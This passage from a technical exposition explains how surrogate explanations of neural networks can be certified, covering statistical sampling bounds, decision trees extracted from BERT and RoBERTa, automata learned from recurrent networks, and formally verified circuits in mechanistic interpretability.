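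Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Both networks return the same answers, so we would send both the same queries and reach the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. Random queries can also miss the spike, which changes the class on only half a millionth of the square. A million uniform draws all miss that region about 61% of the time.

The argument assumes that we know only the network's answers. If we know more, a few queries can be conclusive. Suppose we know that the score never changes by more than the total change in the two inputs, which is true of *N*. At (0.1, 0.1), the centre of one corner box, the score is 0. Every point in that box is within a total distance of 0.2 from the centre, so the score there is at most 0.2 and the class is 0. The scores at the centres of the other three boxes are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3, which also determine the class throughout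 those boxes. Four queries therefore certify the toy tree on all four boxes.

The spike rises 500 times as steeply as this limit allows. But queries alone can't establish the limit, for the same reason they can't rule out a spike. The method also weakens as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, a box of the same width reaches a total distance of 10 from its centre, so one query would no longer be enough to certify the box.

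### The statistical substitute

If we accept some disagreement, random queries are enough. Fix a surrogate and a distribution, and suppose the models disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. One random input then shows agreement with probability less than 1 − ε, and *n* independent inputs all show agreement with probability less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The right-hand side is at most δ when

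$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

So if we test at least that many samples and find no disagreement, we can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the models disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, compare this to inspecting a large shipment by opening a few random boxes.

| Disagreement at most | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
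|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 70 |
| 1% | 300 | 691 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 6,908 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, but halving the bound on disagreement doubles the number needed. That number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so a huge network needs no more samples than the toy one.

The confidence level applies to the test, not to any particular surrogate. If someone submits only surrogates that disagree with the network on 1.1% of inputs, about 3.6% of them will pass the 300-sample test. All of their certificates will be false, even though the test's error rate is below the stated limit.

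If the toy pair agrees on 20 random samples, we can claim with 95% confidence that the two models disagree on at most 15% of inputs from the sampled distribution. Under the uniform distribution they disagree on 18.75%, so the claim would be false, but the chance that 20 uniform samples all miss the disagreement is only 0.8125^20, or about 1.6%. Samples drawn only from the four corners will miss it no matter how many we draw. The resulting certificate is correct for the corner distribution but doesn't bound the disagreement over the rest of the square.

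An unsuitable sampling distribution can hide a difference almost completely. Chen and colleagues, who test computer programs by sampling inputs, give the example of a branch that runs only when two 64-bit integers are both zero. A uniformly sampled input reaches it with probability 2^−128. They therefore use a sampler that targets rarely taken branches, so their guarantee applies to the inputs that sampler produces, not to those that occur in everyday use.

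### Why the samples must be fresh

The derivation assumes that the surrogate is fixed before any samples are drawn. If we test the surrogate on the same samples we used to build it, agreement on them may be no evidence of agreement elsewhere. For example, a surrogate could store the network's classes at 300 sampled points of the square and return class 0 everywhere else. It would agree with the toy network on all 300 points but disagree on 43.75% of the square, which is the area of the class-1 band.

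Reusing samples is possible if we account for every surrogate that the explainer might have chosen. Let *H* be the set of candidates. Each bad candidate passes with probability at most *e*^(−ε*n*), so the probability that any of them passes is at most |*H*| times that. The requirement becomes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 1% disagreement and 95% confidence, 1,000 candidates require 991 samples, compared with 300 for a single candidate. The number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but the number of possible trees grows very quickly with their size.

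Similar accounting works for surrogates with adjustable numbers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, present DeepPAC, which fits an affine formula to a network's scores in a small box around an input, along with a margin that covers the largest error on the samples. The theorem behind it guarantees that the formula stays within the margin on all but a share ε of the box if

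$$n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m\right),$$

where *m* is the number of fitted quantities. An affine formula over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit has 785 coefficients, counting the constant, so a 1% bound with 95% confidence takes about 158,000 samples. A fresh test of a finished formula with a fixed margin needs only 300, provided none of them falls outside the margin.

DeepPAC then calculates the exact worst value of the formula in the box. If the correct class still wins after subtracting the margin, then at the stated confidence the network chooses that class on all but a share ε of the box. Because DeepPAC queries the network only to fit the formula, Li and colleagues could apply it to an image network with almost 37 million hidden neurons, far more than the hundreds or thousands they consider typical for formal verification tools.

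A guarantee for a surrogate chosen partly for readability must also account for the search that found it. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, search for all the best trade-offs between readability and agreement with the black box on a sample. Their readability score rewards decision diagrams that are small and use tests the user prefers. One of their black boxes decides when an aircraft can rely on its camera while taxiing. The most accurate of three diagrams agreed with it on 94% of samples and scored 0.71 for readability, while another agreed on 90% and scored 0.89. A user might reasonably prefer the second. Because the search compared many diagrams on the same sample, a guarantee for the chosen one needs either fresh samples or a sample large enough to cover the whole search.

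### Why repeated tests use up confidence

When a surrogate fails the test, we can refit it and test again, as in the solver loop of the previous section. Each round needs new samples, because we used the old ones to refit the surrogate. Each round also gives a bad surrogate another chance to pass. If we test 20 surrogates that each disagree with the network on slightly more than 1% of inputs, using 300 samples each time, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%.

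The remedy is to divide the permitted error δ among the rounds. Angluin, whose work on learning from queries underlies much of this section, allows δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second and so on, so the total stays below δ however many rounds there are. Chen and colleagues give the resulting number of samples for round *i*, which in the notation used here is

$$n_i=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil.$$

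For a 1% error tolerance and 95% confidence, the first round needs 369 samples, the fifth 647 and the tenth 993. Reporting only the successful round and its 300 samples therefore overstates the confidence.

### Decision trees extracted from language models

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. Each test sentence gives a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation, and the missing word is the pronoun. The model's choice between "he" and "she" is the class. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make 360 sentences, which the trees describe with 22 yes-or-no features.

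The TREPAC algorithm draws a sample of sentences, labels them by querying the model, and grows a tree until the tree makes at most *k* errors on the sample or reaches a size limit. Unlike TREPAN, it doesn't generate extra samples for individual nodes, because that would change the distribution the guarantee applies to.

They allow a few errors because small trees rarely fit every sample. According to their theorem, every tree in *H* with at most *k* errors disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of inputs, with confidence 1 − δ, if *n* is at least *k*/ε and

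$$n\ge\frac1\varepsilon\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}+k\right]+k.$$

The proof contains errors that can make this number too small. For two candidate trees with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *k* = 0, the bound is negative, which implies that one sample is enough. But a tree that disagrees with the network on 2% of inputs passes a one-sample test 98% of the time.

This problem doesn't affect the experiments. They use ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and a direct binomial calculation supports their sample sizes if we accept the value used for |*H*|, which is the number of internal nodes raised to the power 22. This value is more than large enough for trees with up to ten internal nodes. The guarantee is less secure for the largest trees, because with 18 nodes there are more ways to arrange and label the tests than this value allows for, though many of the resulting trees are equivalent.

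The samples ranged from 124 sentences, for trees with three internal nodes and no errors, to 546, for trees with 18 nodes and up to 15 errors. Since there are only 360 sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could also calculate the exact disagreement. The table shows averages over ten runs with ten internal nodes, 409 samples and up to ten permitted errors:

| Model | Sentences with a different pronoun | Fidelity on all 360 |
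|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 | 97.3% |
| BERT-base | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 99.1% |

These figures are much better than the guaranteed 80%. Obtaining them by querying all 360 sentences also takes fewer queries than drawing 409 with repetition, and it leaves no uncertainty. The study is therefore most useful as a check of the method, which would save queries only on a much larger domain.

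A fresh test could support the same 80% claim with 12 samples if the tree agreed with the network on all of them. But a tree with 94.4% fidelity would do that only about half the time, so a practical test has to allow some disagreements.

The trees split mostly on occupation. The most common rule, "nurse means female", made up half of the rules that Ozaki and colleagues tallied, followed by rules that assign "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers. The statistical guarantee alone would be weak support for these findings. Each occupation appears in 45 sentences, or 12.5% of the total, so a tree allowed to disagree with the network on 20% of sentences could be wrong about every nurse. The exact counts rule this out, since even the worst average is only about 20 disagreements.

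### Learning automata from queries

Many networks read sequences of any length, so their domain is infinite even with only two symbols. A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, after each one. A natural surrogate is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states. Each symbol moves it from one state to another, and it accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in.

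Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns such automata from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

Suppose a network accepts a string of *a*'s and *b*'s when the number of *a*'s is divisible by three. L* begins with membership queries on short strings. The network accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a", "aa" and "ab". Two states are enough to explain these answers, so L* proposes an automaton that accepts every string without an *a*. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts but the automaton rejects. L* infers that "a" and "aa" must lead to different states, because adding an *a* to "a" gives a rejected string, while adding an *a* to "aa" gives an accepted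 one. Its next proposal has three states and is correct.

If both kinds of query are answered correctly, L* finds the smallest equivalent automaton whenever one exists, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states. The network can answer membership queries, but equivalence queries are hard because trying finitely many strings can't establish that the automaton and the network agree on all of them.

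Angluin instead tests each proposed automaton on random strings, with the increasing sample sizes given above. The final automaton has a PAC guarantee, but only for the distribution that produced the strings, and every distribution makes long strings rare. If each string ends with probability 0.1 after every symbol, fewer than 3 in 100,000 are longer than 100 symbols, so the automaton could be wrong on all of these long strings and still pass.

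#### Reading the hidden states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*) searched for counterexamples more efficiently by reading the network's hidden states, so their method needs more than query access. It divides the hidden-state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It then runs the same strings through this automaton and the one L* produced.

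If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently during the comparison, that string is a counterexample. A subtler conflict occurs when two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* never proposes redundant states, so there must be some continuation that the automaton accepts from one of these states and rejects from the other. Weiss and colleagues add that continuation to both strings and query the network. If the automaton misclassifies either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also classifies the two extended strings differently, so the cell is too coarse, and they split it in two and start again.

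The search starts with a single cell and ends when it finds no more conflicts. Every counterexample it returns is genuine, because the network has classified it. But Weiss and colleagues point out that ending without conflicts doesn't prove equivalence, because the search explores each cell from only one hidden state, and other states in the same cell may behave differently. For some networks the search also takes too long and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set time or size limits and return the last proposal.

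The counterexamples were valuable in themselves because they showed that some of the networks had not learned the intended rule. These networks had classified every training and test string correctly, but the method still found strings that they got wrong.

### Limits that remain with full access

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two recurrent networks are equivalent, even given their weights. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can always answer. For any program, one can build a recurrent network that simulates it and changes its output only if the program stops. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one whose output never changes would solve the halting problem.

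Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) extend this to surrogates in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They study recurrent ReLU networks that assign a weight to each string, and prove that equivalence between such a network and a probabilistic automaton is undecidable. Equivalence on strings up to a given length is decidable but EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every case, whereas coNP-completeness only makes such an algorithm unlikely.

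A simple surrogate doesn't make the problem easier, as with the one-leaf tree in the previous section. The proof in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) compares the network with an automaton that has one state and one symbol, and stops with probability ½ at each step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

These results assume arithmetic with unlimited precision, because the constructed networks store a program's whole memory in the digits of a few neurons. A deployed network rounds its numbers and so has finitely many hidden states, which makes equivalence decidable in principle. But 100 neurons with 32 bits each allow up to 2^3200 hidden states, which is too many to check one by one.

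Marzouk and de la Higuera also have a positive result for networks whose string probabilities are known to add up to 1. An algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that such a network and the automaton assign to the same string. One way is to list strings until the unlisted ones have a total probability below ε in both models. The two models' probabilities for any unlisted string then differ by less than ε, and we can compare the listed strings directly. This needs only finitely many queries, provided each returns an exact probability.

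Here too, knowing something about the network removes the need for infinitely many queries, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. A string of 20 symbols, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10^−20. With an allowed error of ε = 0.001, the automaton could give that string a probability millions of times higher, or zero.

### Register automata and a test that tolerates errors

Finite automata are poorly suited to sequences of numbers such as prices or sensor readings, because they can't store one value and compare it with a later one. A register automaton can, because it also has a few registers for storing values. For example, it needs one register, holding the previous value, to recognize strictly increasing sequences.

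Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, extract such automata using only the network's answers. Their explainer starts with an automaton and changes it at random. It usually keeps changes that improve agreement with the labelled samples, but occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The search offers no guarantee about the result, so any guarantee must come from the test that follows.

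The test draws *n* fresh sequences and permits a fixed number of disagreements. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the observed share of disagreements falls more than γ below the true share with probability at most

$$e^{-2n\gamma^2}.$$

Hong and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and allow a 5% chance of error, which requires 600 sequences. They accept an automaton if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of them (5%). With 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate is then at most 10%.

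A test that allows no disagreements would need only 30 sequences to support the same claim. But an automaton with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass that test only 40% of the time, while it would almost always pass the 600-sequence test. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a conservative bound. For 30 disagreements in 600 sequences, an exact binomial calculation would guarantee about 93% agreement instead of 90%.

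A second check tests the network's stability. For each sequence on which the two models agree, an exact algorithm searches for a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently. If it finds one, Hong and colleagues query the network on it. If the network also changes its classification, they have proved that the network is unstable at the original sequence. If not, the nearby sequence is a counterexample to the automaton, which they use to refine the automaton.

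The experiments ran this loop on 19 tasks, using two kinds of network and five distance measures for each, which makes 190 runs. The tasks included recognizing simple string patterns, recognizing rising and falling trends, and telling the digit 1 from other digits by the average brightness of each image row.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Automaton accepted | 38 |
| Network proved unstable | 142 |
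| No verdict after ten rounds | 10 |

The accepted automata agreed with the network on at least 95.2% of their test sequences, with a median of 99.6%. Most runs, however, ended by finding two nearby sequences that the network classifies differently. This finding needs no statistical guarantee, because the automaton only suggests where to look and anyone can confirm the change of class with two queries. The result also depends heavily on which sequences count as nearby. When only the last value could change, 21 of 38 runs ended in acceptance, but none did under edit distance, which also permits insertions and deletions.

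Because a run can involve up to ten tests, Hong and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of rounds, which for ten rounds means 1,060 sequences per test. Their experiments used 600, so Hoeffding's inequality supports only 50% confidence over a whole run. But the inequality is conservative here. An automaton with more than 10% disagreement passes a single test less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the claim of 90% agreement remains well supported after ten rounds.

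### When the architecture is known

The spike at the start of this section took five extra neurons. Someone who knows the network's architecture (how many neurons it has and how they connect) may be able to rule out such additions. In the simplest case, the score is known to be a single affine formula in two inputs. Three queries at points that don't lie on one line then determine both coefficients and the constant, and therefore the score everywhere.

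In principle, finitely many queries can also determine the whole function of a ReLU network with a known architecture, under suitable conditions. These include exact scores and no redundant neurons, because a redundant neuron could still produce a spike between the queries. The toy network has no redundant neurons, since each of its two neurons visibly bends the score, at *s* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The weights need not be unique, because swapping two neurons doesn't change the function.

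Once the function is known, methods that require weights can certify a surrogate on every input in the domain. The certificate then depends on the network having the architecture its owner claims, which queries alone can't confirm.

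## Can a circuit or program extracted from a network be certified?

The trees and automata described so far are new models that imitate the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms a network has learned, instead look for a surrogate inside the network. They search for the components behind one behaviour, such as closing quotation marks, and call these components a circuit. The circuit takes the same inputs as the network and computes its outputs with fewer components, so it is a surrogate for that behaviour. Researchers often also describe the circuit with a short program, such as "find the opening quotation mark and repeat it". The program is a surrogate for the circuit, and also for the network if the circuit and network agree.

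To run a circuit on its own, we have to decide what the network's other components output. Researchers call this patching. Zero patching sets those outputs to 0, and mean patching sets them to their averages over some data.

The choice of patch can change which class a circuit gives. Suppose our circuit is the toy network's first neuron, and we patch the second. At (1, 0) the second neuron outputs 0, so with zero patching the circuit scores 0.5, like the network, and gives class 1. But the second neuron's average output over the square is 1/6, so with mean patching the circuit scores 0.5 − 2/6, or about 0.17, and gives class 0. Anyone who claims that a circuit matches a network must therefore say which patch they used.

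### Circuits that fit the sampled prompts

Researchers usually judge a circuit by running it on a sample of prompts. They can't compare it with a known correct circuit because there is no established way to obtain one for real-world transformers, the type of network behind today's language models (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*). But agreement on sampled prompts is weak evidence for a circuit, for the same reasons as for a tree.

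Somani's preprint (May 2026, revised July) documents this problem unusually carefully. Somani trained a language model the size of GPT-2 and looked for circuits for two tasks, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each round, Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on a fresh set, then added the used test prompts to the selection set for the next round.

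| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the first round, the bracket circuit was correct on every prompt used to select it but failed on nine new ones. An earlier pilot had looked perfect on 128 prompts, but these were only 16 distinct prompts, each repeated eight times.

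The last bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 edges (connections between components) and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A circuit that large hardly simplifies the model. The quote circuit needed only 17 edges, although both tasks require the same algorithm with different symbols. The difference must come from how this model learned the two tasks.

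The quote circuit's late failure is unsurprising. By the sampling bound in the previous section, if two models agree on 256 random prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they disagree on at most 1.2% of prompts. Even this bound assumes that the prompts are drawn at random, but Somani's came from a deterministic generator.

The sample also influences which circuit researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by certifying that the discovered circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The method uses randomized smoothing. It repeats the search on random subsets of the dataset and abstains on components whose membership is too uncertain. The guarantee covers the stability of the search, so a certified circuit could still disagree with the network on many inputs.

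### Certifying a circuit over a region

To certify agreement itself, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sampled inputs with continuous regions around them. They call a circuit *C* input-robust on a region *Z* if

$$\forall z\in Z:\;\lVert f_C(z\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f(z)\rVert_p\le\delta,$$

where C̄ is everything outside the circuit and α is the list of fixed values that replace its outputs. This is essentially epsilon-equivalence with a circuit as the surrogate.

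To prove it, they connect a copy of the circuit and the full network to a shared input, like the pairs of models in the earlier solver queries. This "siamese encoding" lets an ordinary network verifier treat the pair as one larger network.

In the toy example, the circuit made of the first neuron with zero patching agrees exactly with the network at (1, 0). Let *Z* be the box of radius 0.2 around that point, and let δ be 0.1. The verifier can return the counterexample (1, 0.2), where the circuit scores 0.7 and the network 0.3, so the circuit is not input-robust at this tolerance. The circuit would pass with δ = 0.4, and it gives the right class throughout the box.

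#### Varying the patch

Input robustness still depends on one chosen patch. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness, which fixes the input *x* and varies the patch:

$$\forall \alpha\in H_{\bar C}(Z):\;\lVert f_C(x\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f(x)\rVert_p\le\delta.$$

Here *H* contains every combination of values that the components outside the circuit can take when the network runs on an input in *Z*. It therefore excludes zero for any neuron that never outputs zero on those inputs.

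The encoding now needs two inputs. The full network runs on a varying input *z*, and the verifier copies the outputs of the components outside the circuit into the circuit's run on *x*. A version with three branches can check both kinds of robustness at once.

For the toy circuit at *x* = (1, 0), the second neuron's output ranges from 0 to 0.2 on the box, so the patched score ranges from 0.5 down to 0.1. It again differs from the network's score by up to 0.4. This time the class can change, because a patch of 0.125 or more lowers the score to 0.25 or below. On this box, the circuit therefore keeps the right class under zero patching but not under every realistic patch.

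#### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks. For each group of three images, they started from the full network and removed components one at a time, as long as the circuit stayed within the tolerance. The sampling version checked the tolerance only on the three images. The certified version proved that the tolerance held for every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of one of the three. The table gives average circuit sizes, and its fourth column shows how many of the circuits found by the sampling version passed the certified version's test.

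| Task | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

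All the certified circuits passed, which was guaranteed because the search that found them had already applied the same test. Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find. The sampled circuits might have done better if their search had also tried slightly altered images, so the comparison doesn't show how well a more careful sampling method would perform.

The gap also depends on the relation being certified. These results concern the score of the correct class, which on MNIST was allowed to differ by up to 2 between circuit and network. When the circuit instead had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed. They averaged about 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified circuits. The sampled circuits may therefore be more reliable than the table suggests for a user who cares only about the predicted class.

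Larger input regions require larger circuits. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits passed. The certified ones kept about 29 of the 34 neurons, which makes them hardly easier to read than the full network.

In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching passed the certified test, excluding cases where the verifier timed out. Timeouts made up 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of 72 filters. On MNIST, however, the certified circuits had 17 neurons, fewer than the 20 for zero patching and 19 for mean patching. Requiring a proof doesn't always make a circuit larger, perhaps because zeros and averages disturb a network more than values it actually produces.

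One CIFAR-10 example suggests why sampling can drop a component that the circuit needs. An adversarial change to a picture of a bird mainly altered the area below the bird. The certified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. That filter was the only one in the certified circuit's first layer that responded positively in the altered area. Hadad and colleagues present this as an informal observation.

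These certificates are local, like LIME's explanations. Each covers small regions around three images, and three other images of the same digit may produce a different circuit.

### When is a circuit minimal?

A circuit that contains the whole network agrees with it trivially, so a certificate of agreement is useful only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a network that takes two yes-or-no inputs. It has six components, whose outputs are

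$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0,$$

where ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal pairs cancel, so its output is always *x*₂. A circuit uses only some of the components, and it agrees with the network if its output is also always *x*₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a circuit that agrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | *v*₁, *v*₆ |
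| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks agreement | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks agreement | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit agrees | *v*₁ |

In the quasi-minimal example, *v*₆ does nothing, so we can remove it. (Hadad and colleagues use the circuit *v*₁ to *v*₅ as their example, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks agreement.) In the locally minimal example, removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks agreement, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which is correct. We can't remove anything from the circuit *v*₂, *v*₄ without breaking agreement, yet it is twice as large as necessary. It also describes a different computation from *v*₁, although both circuits are always correct.

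Stronger kinds of minimality take more checks, each of which is a solver query. For the 34 neurons of the MNIST network, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six checks. Trying to remove each neuron once takes 34 checks. Repeating this until no single neuron can be removed guarantees local minimality but may take up to 595.

#### When adding a component breaks agreement

Removing components one at a time can miss smaller circuits because adding a component sometimes makes a circuit worse. Near the corner (1, 1) of the square, the toy network always gives class 0. With zero patching, an empty circuit scores 0 and also gives class 0. Adding the first neuron raises the score above 1, so the circuit wrongly gives class 1. Adding the second neuron as well restores class 0.

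Suppose a search starts from the full toy network and first tries to remove the second neuron. It has to keep that neuron, because the first alone gives the wrong class. It then removes the first neuron and stops, although a second pass would remove the remaining neuron too. An empty circuit is valid when the answer never changes within the region. One occurred in the MNIST experiments, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from their results.

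The relation is called monotonic if adding components never breaks agreement. A single pass is then guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit. Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of every valid circuit. Suppose removing neuron 4 breaks agreement, and so does removing neurons 7 and 9 together. Every valid circuit must then contain neuron 4 and at least one of 7 and 9, so it has at least two neurons. Given a complete list of such "blocking sets", the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of each is the smallest valid circuit.

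Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 MNIST images, which took thousands of queries per image. The search gave a lower bound on circuit size, and some of the circuits found by single passes matched it.

The proof of monotonicity requires both kinds of robustness together, with patches from a region that contains all the inputs. It also makes a strong assumption about the network, that if one input produces certain values in some components and another input produces certain values in others, then some single input produces all of them together. The toy network violates this assumption because its first neuron outputs 0 at (0, 0) and its second outputs 1 at (1, 1), but no input produces both values. Trained networks probably violate it too, since their neurons all respond to the same image. The minimality guarantees may therefore not apply to them, although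 the certificates of agreement don't depend on this assumption.

### Checking circuits against programs

Somani works with language models and compares circuits with short programs. Besides agreement with the program, he defines three other properties that a solver can check on a stated domain:

| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Projected equivalence | The circuit and the program choose the same candidate token on every prompt |
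| Invariance | Changes that the task should ignore don't change the circuit's choice |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the circuit's choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Small changes to the circuit's last internal values never change its choice |

If the circuit matches the program on every prompt, edge necessity is the same as local minimality with edges as the components, so another circuit with fewer edges might still do the task.

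Robustness covers infinitely many cases but can reduce to simple arithmetic. If the last step is a weighted sum, and *y* is the chosen token, the choice can't change as long as every internal value moves by less than

$$\rho=\min_{t\ne y}\frac{\text{lead of } y \text{ over } t}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1},$$

where *u* is the list of weights for each token, and the denominator adds up the absolute differences between two such lists. In the toy network, the internal values are the outputs of the two neurons, with weights 1 and −2. At (1, 0) the score exceeds the threshold by 0.25, so ρ is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. This protects the choice against changes to the neurons' outputs, but it doesn't by itself bound how far the input can move.

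#### Direct verification

In the simplest of his three approaches, Somani gives the circuit itself to a solver. He applied it to a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, using a quote task and a bracket task with 128 possible inputs each. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six, and the solver verified all four properties for both.

The result was fragile. For a second model trained in the same way, the solver neither proved robustness nor found a violation on half the inputs of each task, even for very small changes. It could not complete the proofs because a normalization layer, which rescales the model's internal values, could switch from one linear formula to another within the permitted range. A model without normalization passed at every tested size of change.

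#### Verification through a small network

When a circuit is too hard to encode, a small ReLU network can stand in for it, as described earlier for chains of projected decisions. Somani used this method to refute the earlier quotation-mark program with a single three-token input, even though the program had agreed on 100% of its dataset. A program for counting brackets passed the same kind of test.

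The refutation is easier to trust than the proof. The original circuit gave the same answer as the small network on the three-token input, so the program was certainly wrong there. The proof for the bracket program applies to the original circuit only if the small network matches that circuit on every input in the domain.

#### Building a circuit that can be verified

Neither approach was practical for a circuit from the GPT-2-sized model. Its attention heads multiply pairs of internal values that both depend on the input, and such products are hard for a solver to handle, especially with hundreds of values. The searches for small circuits had also kept failing on new prompts. Somani therefore changed the model until he could verify part of it, an approach he calls verified distillation.

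He first removed all 25 normalization layers, with 5,000 more training steps to limit the damage. He then replaced two attention heads from the quote circuit with short programs that use tokens' identities and positions to choose which tokens to read. These programs never multiply unknown values together.

At first he retrained the whole model to restore its behaviour. It learned to give the right answers, but removing both programs no longer changed any of its choices, so it didn't need them. The same thing had happened in the small model. He therefore froze everything except the weights that carry the programs' outputs into the rest of the model. With the programs removed, the model is now identical before and after training, so the training can't have created a new way around them.

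The final circuit has three edges, running from the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each token) through the first block of ordinary neurons and one program head to the output. On 1,280 listed prompts, it passed all four tests in 67 seconds. Deleting any of the three edges changed the circuit's choice on 640 prompts, and the smallest ρ was about 0.015, above the required 0.01.

Inserting the programs modestly reduced the model's general ability. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 24.7 to 25.6. An ordinary model trained on the same data had a perplexity of about 23.

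#### What the GPT-2-sized certificate covers

The certificate applies to this modified model. It doesn't show that the original attention heads followed the programs, or that the original model contained a three-edge circuit for the task. Rudin advises building a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Somani does something similar, but makes only a small part of the model readable.

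Even the modified model barely depends on the two selected heads. With both removed, it still makes the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model could already work around these heads before the programs were installed. Removing the whole selected circuit, however, leaves 710 correct choices, only slightly better than guessing. The finding that "every edge is necessary" applies only to the circuit running alone, so it could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the full model depends on each edge.

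The proof of agreement is also a modest result, because there are only 1,280 prompts and anyone can run the circuit and the program on all of them and compare the results, as with the four corners of the toy square. Checking edge necessity takes three more runs per prompt. Robustness is the only property that cannot be checked on a finite list of inputs, and here it requires just the formula for ρ. The solver did no measurable search in the final checks. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare the choices, and sees the value of the framework in the other properties and in a record that others can audit.

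A harder test would use a domain too large to list, such as every prompt up to 20 tokens long. The solver would then have to reason about many prompts at once, and people could learn something from the certificate that they couldn't learn by running the model on each prompt.

### Proofs that measure an explanation

An explanation can make such large domains manageable by showing which cases we can treat together. Suppose the toy network's inputs have two decimal places, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, and we want to prove that it follows the rule "class 1 if the sum is between 0.75 and 1.25". If we knew nothing about the network, we would have to run it on every input, but if we know that the score depends only on the sum, we need only 201 runs, one for each possible sum.

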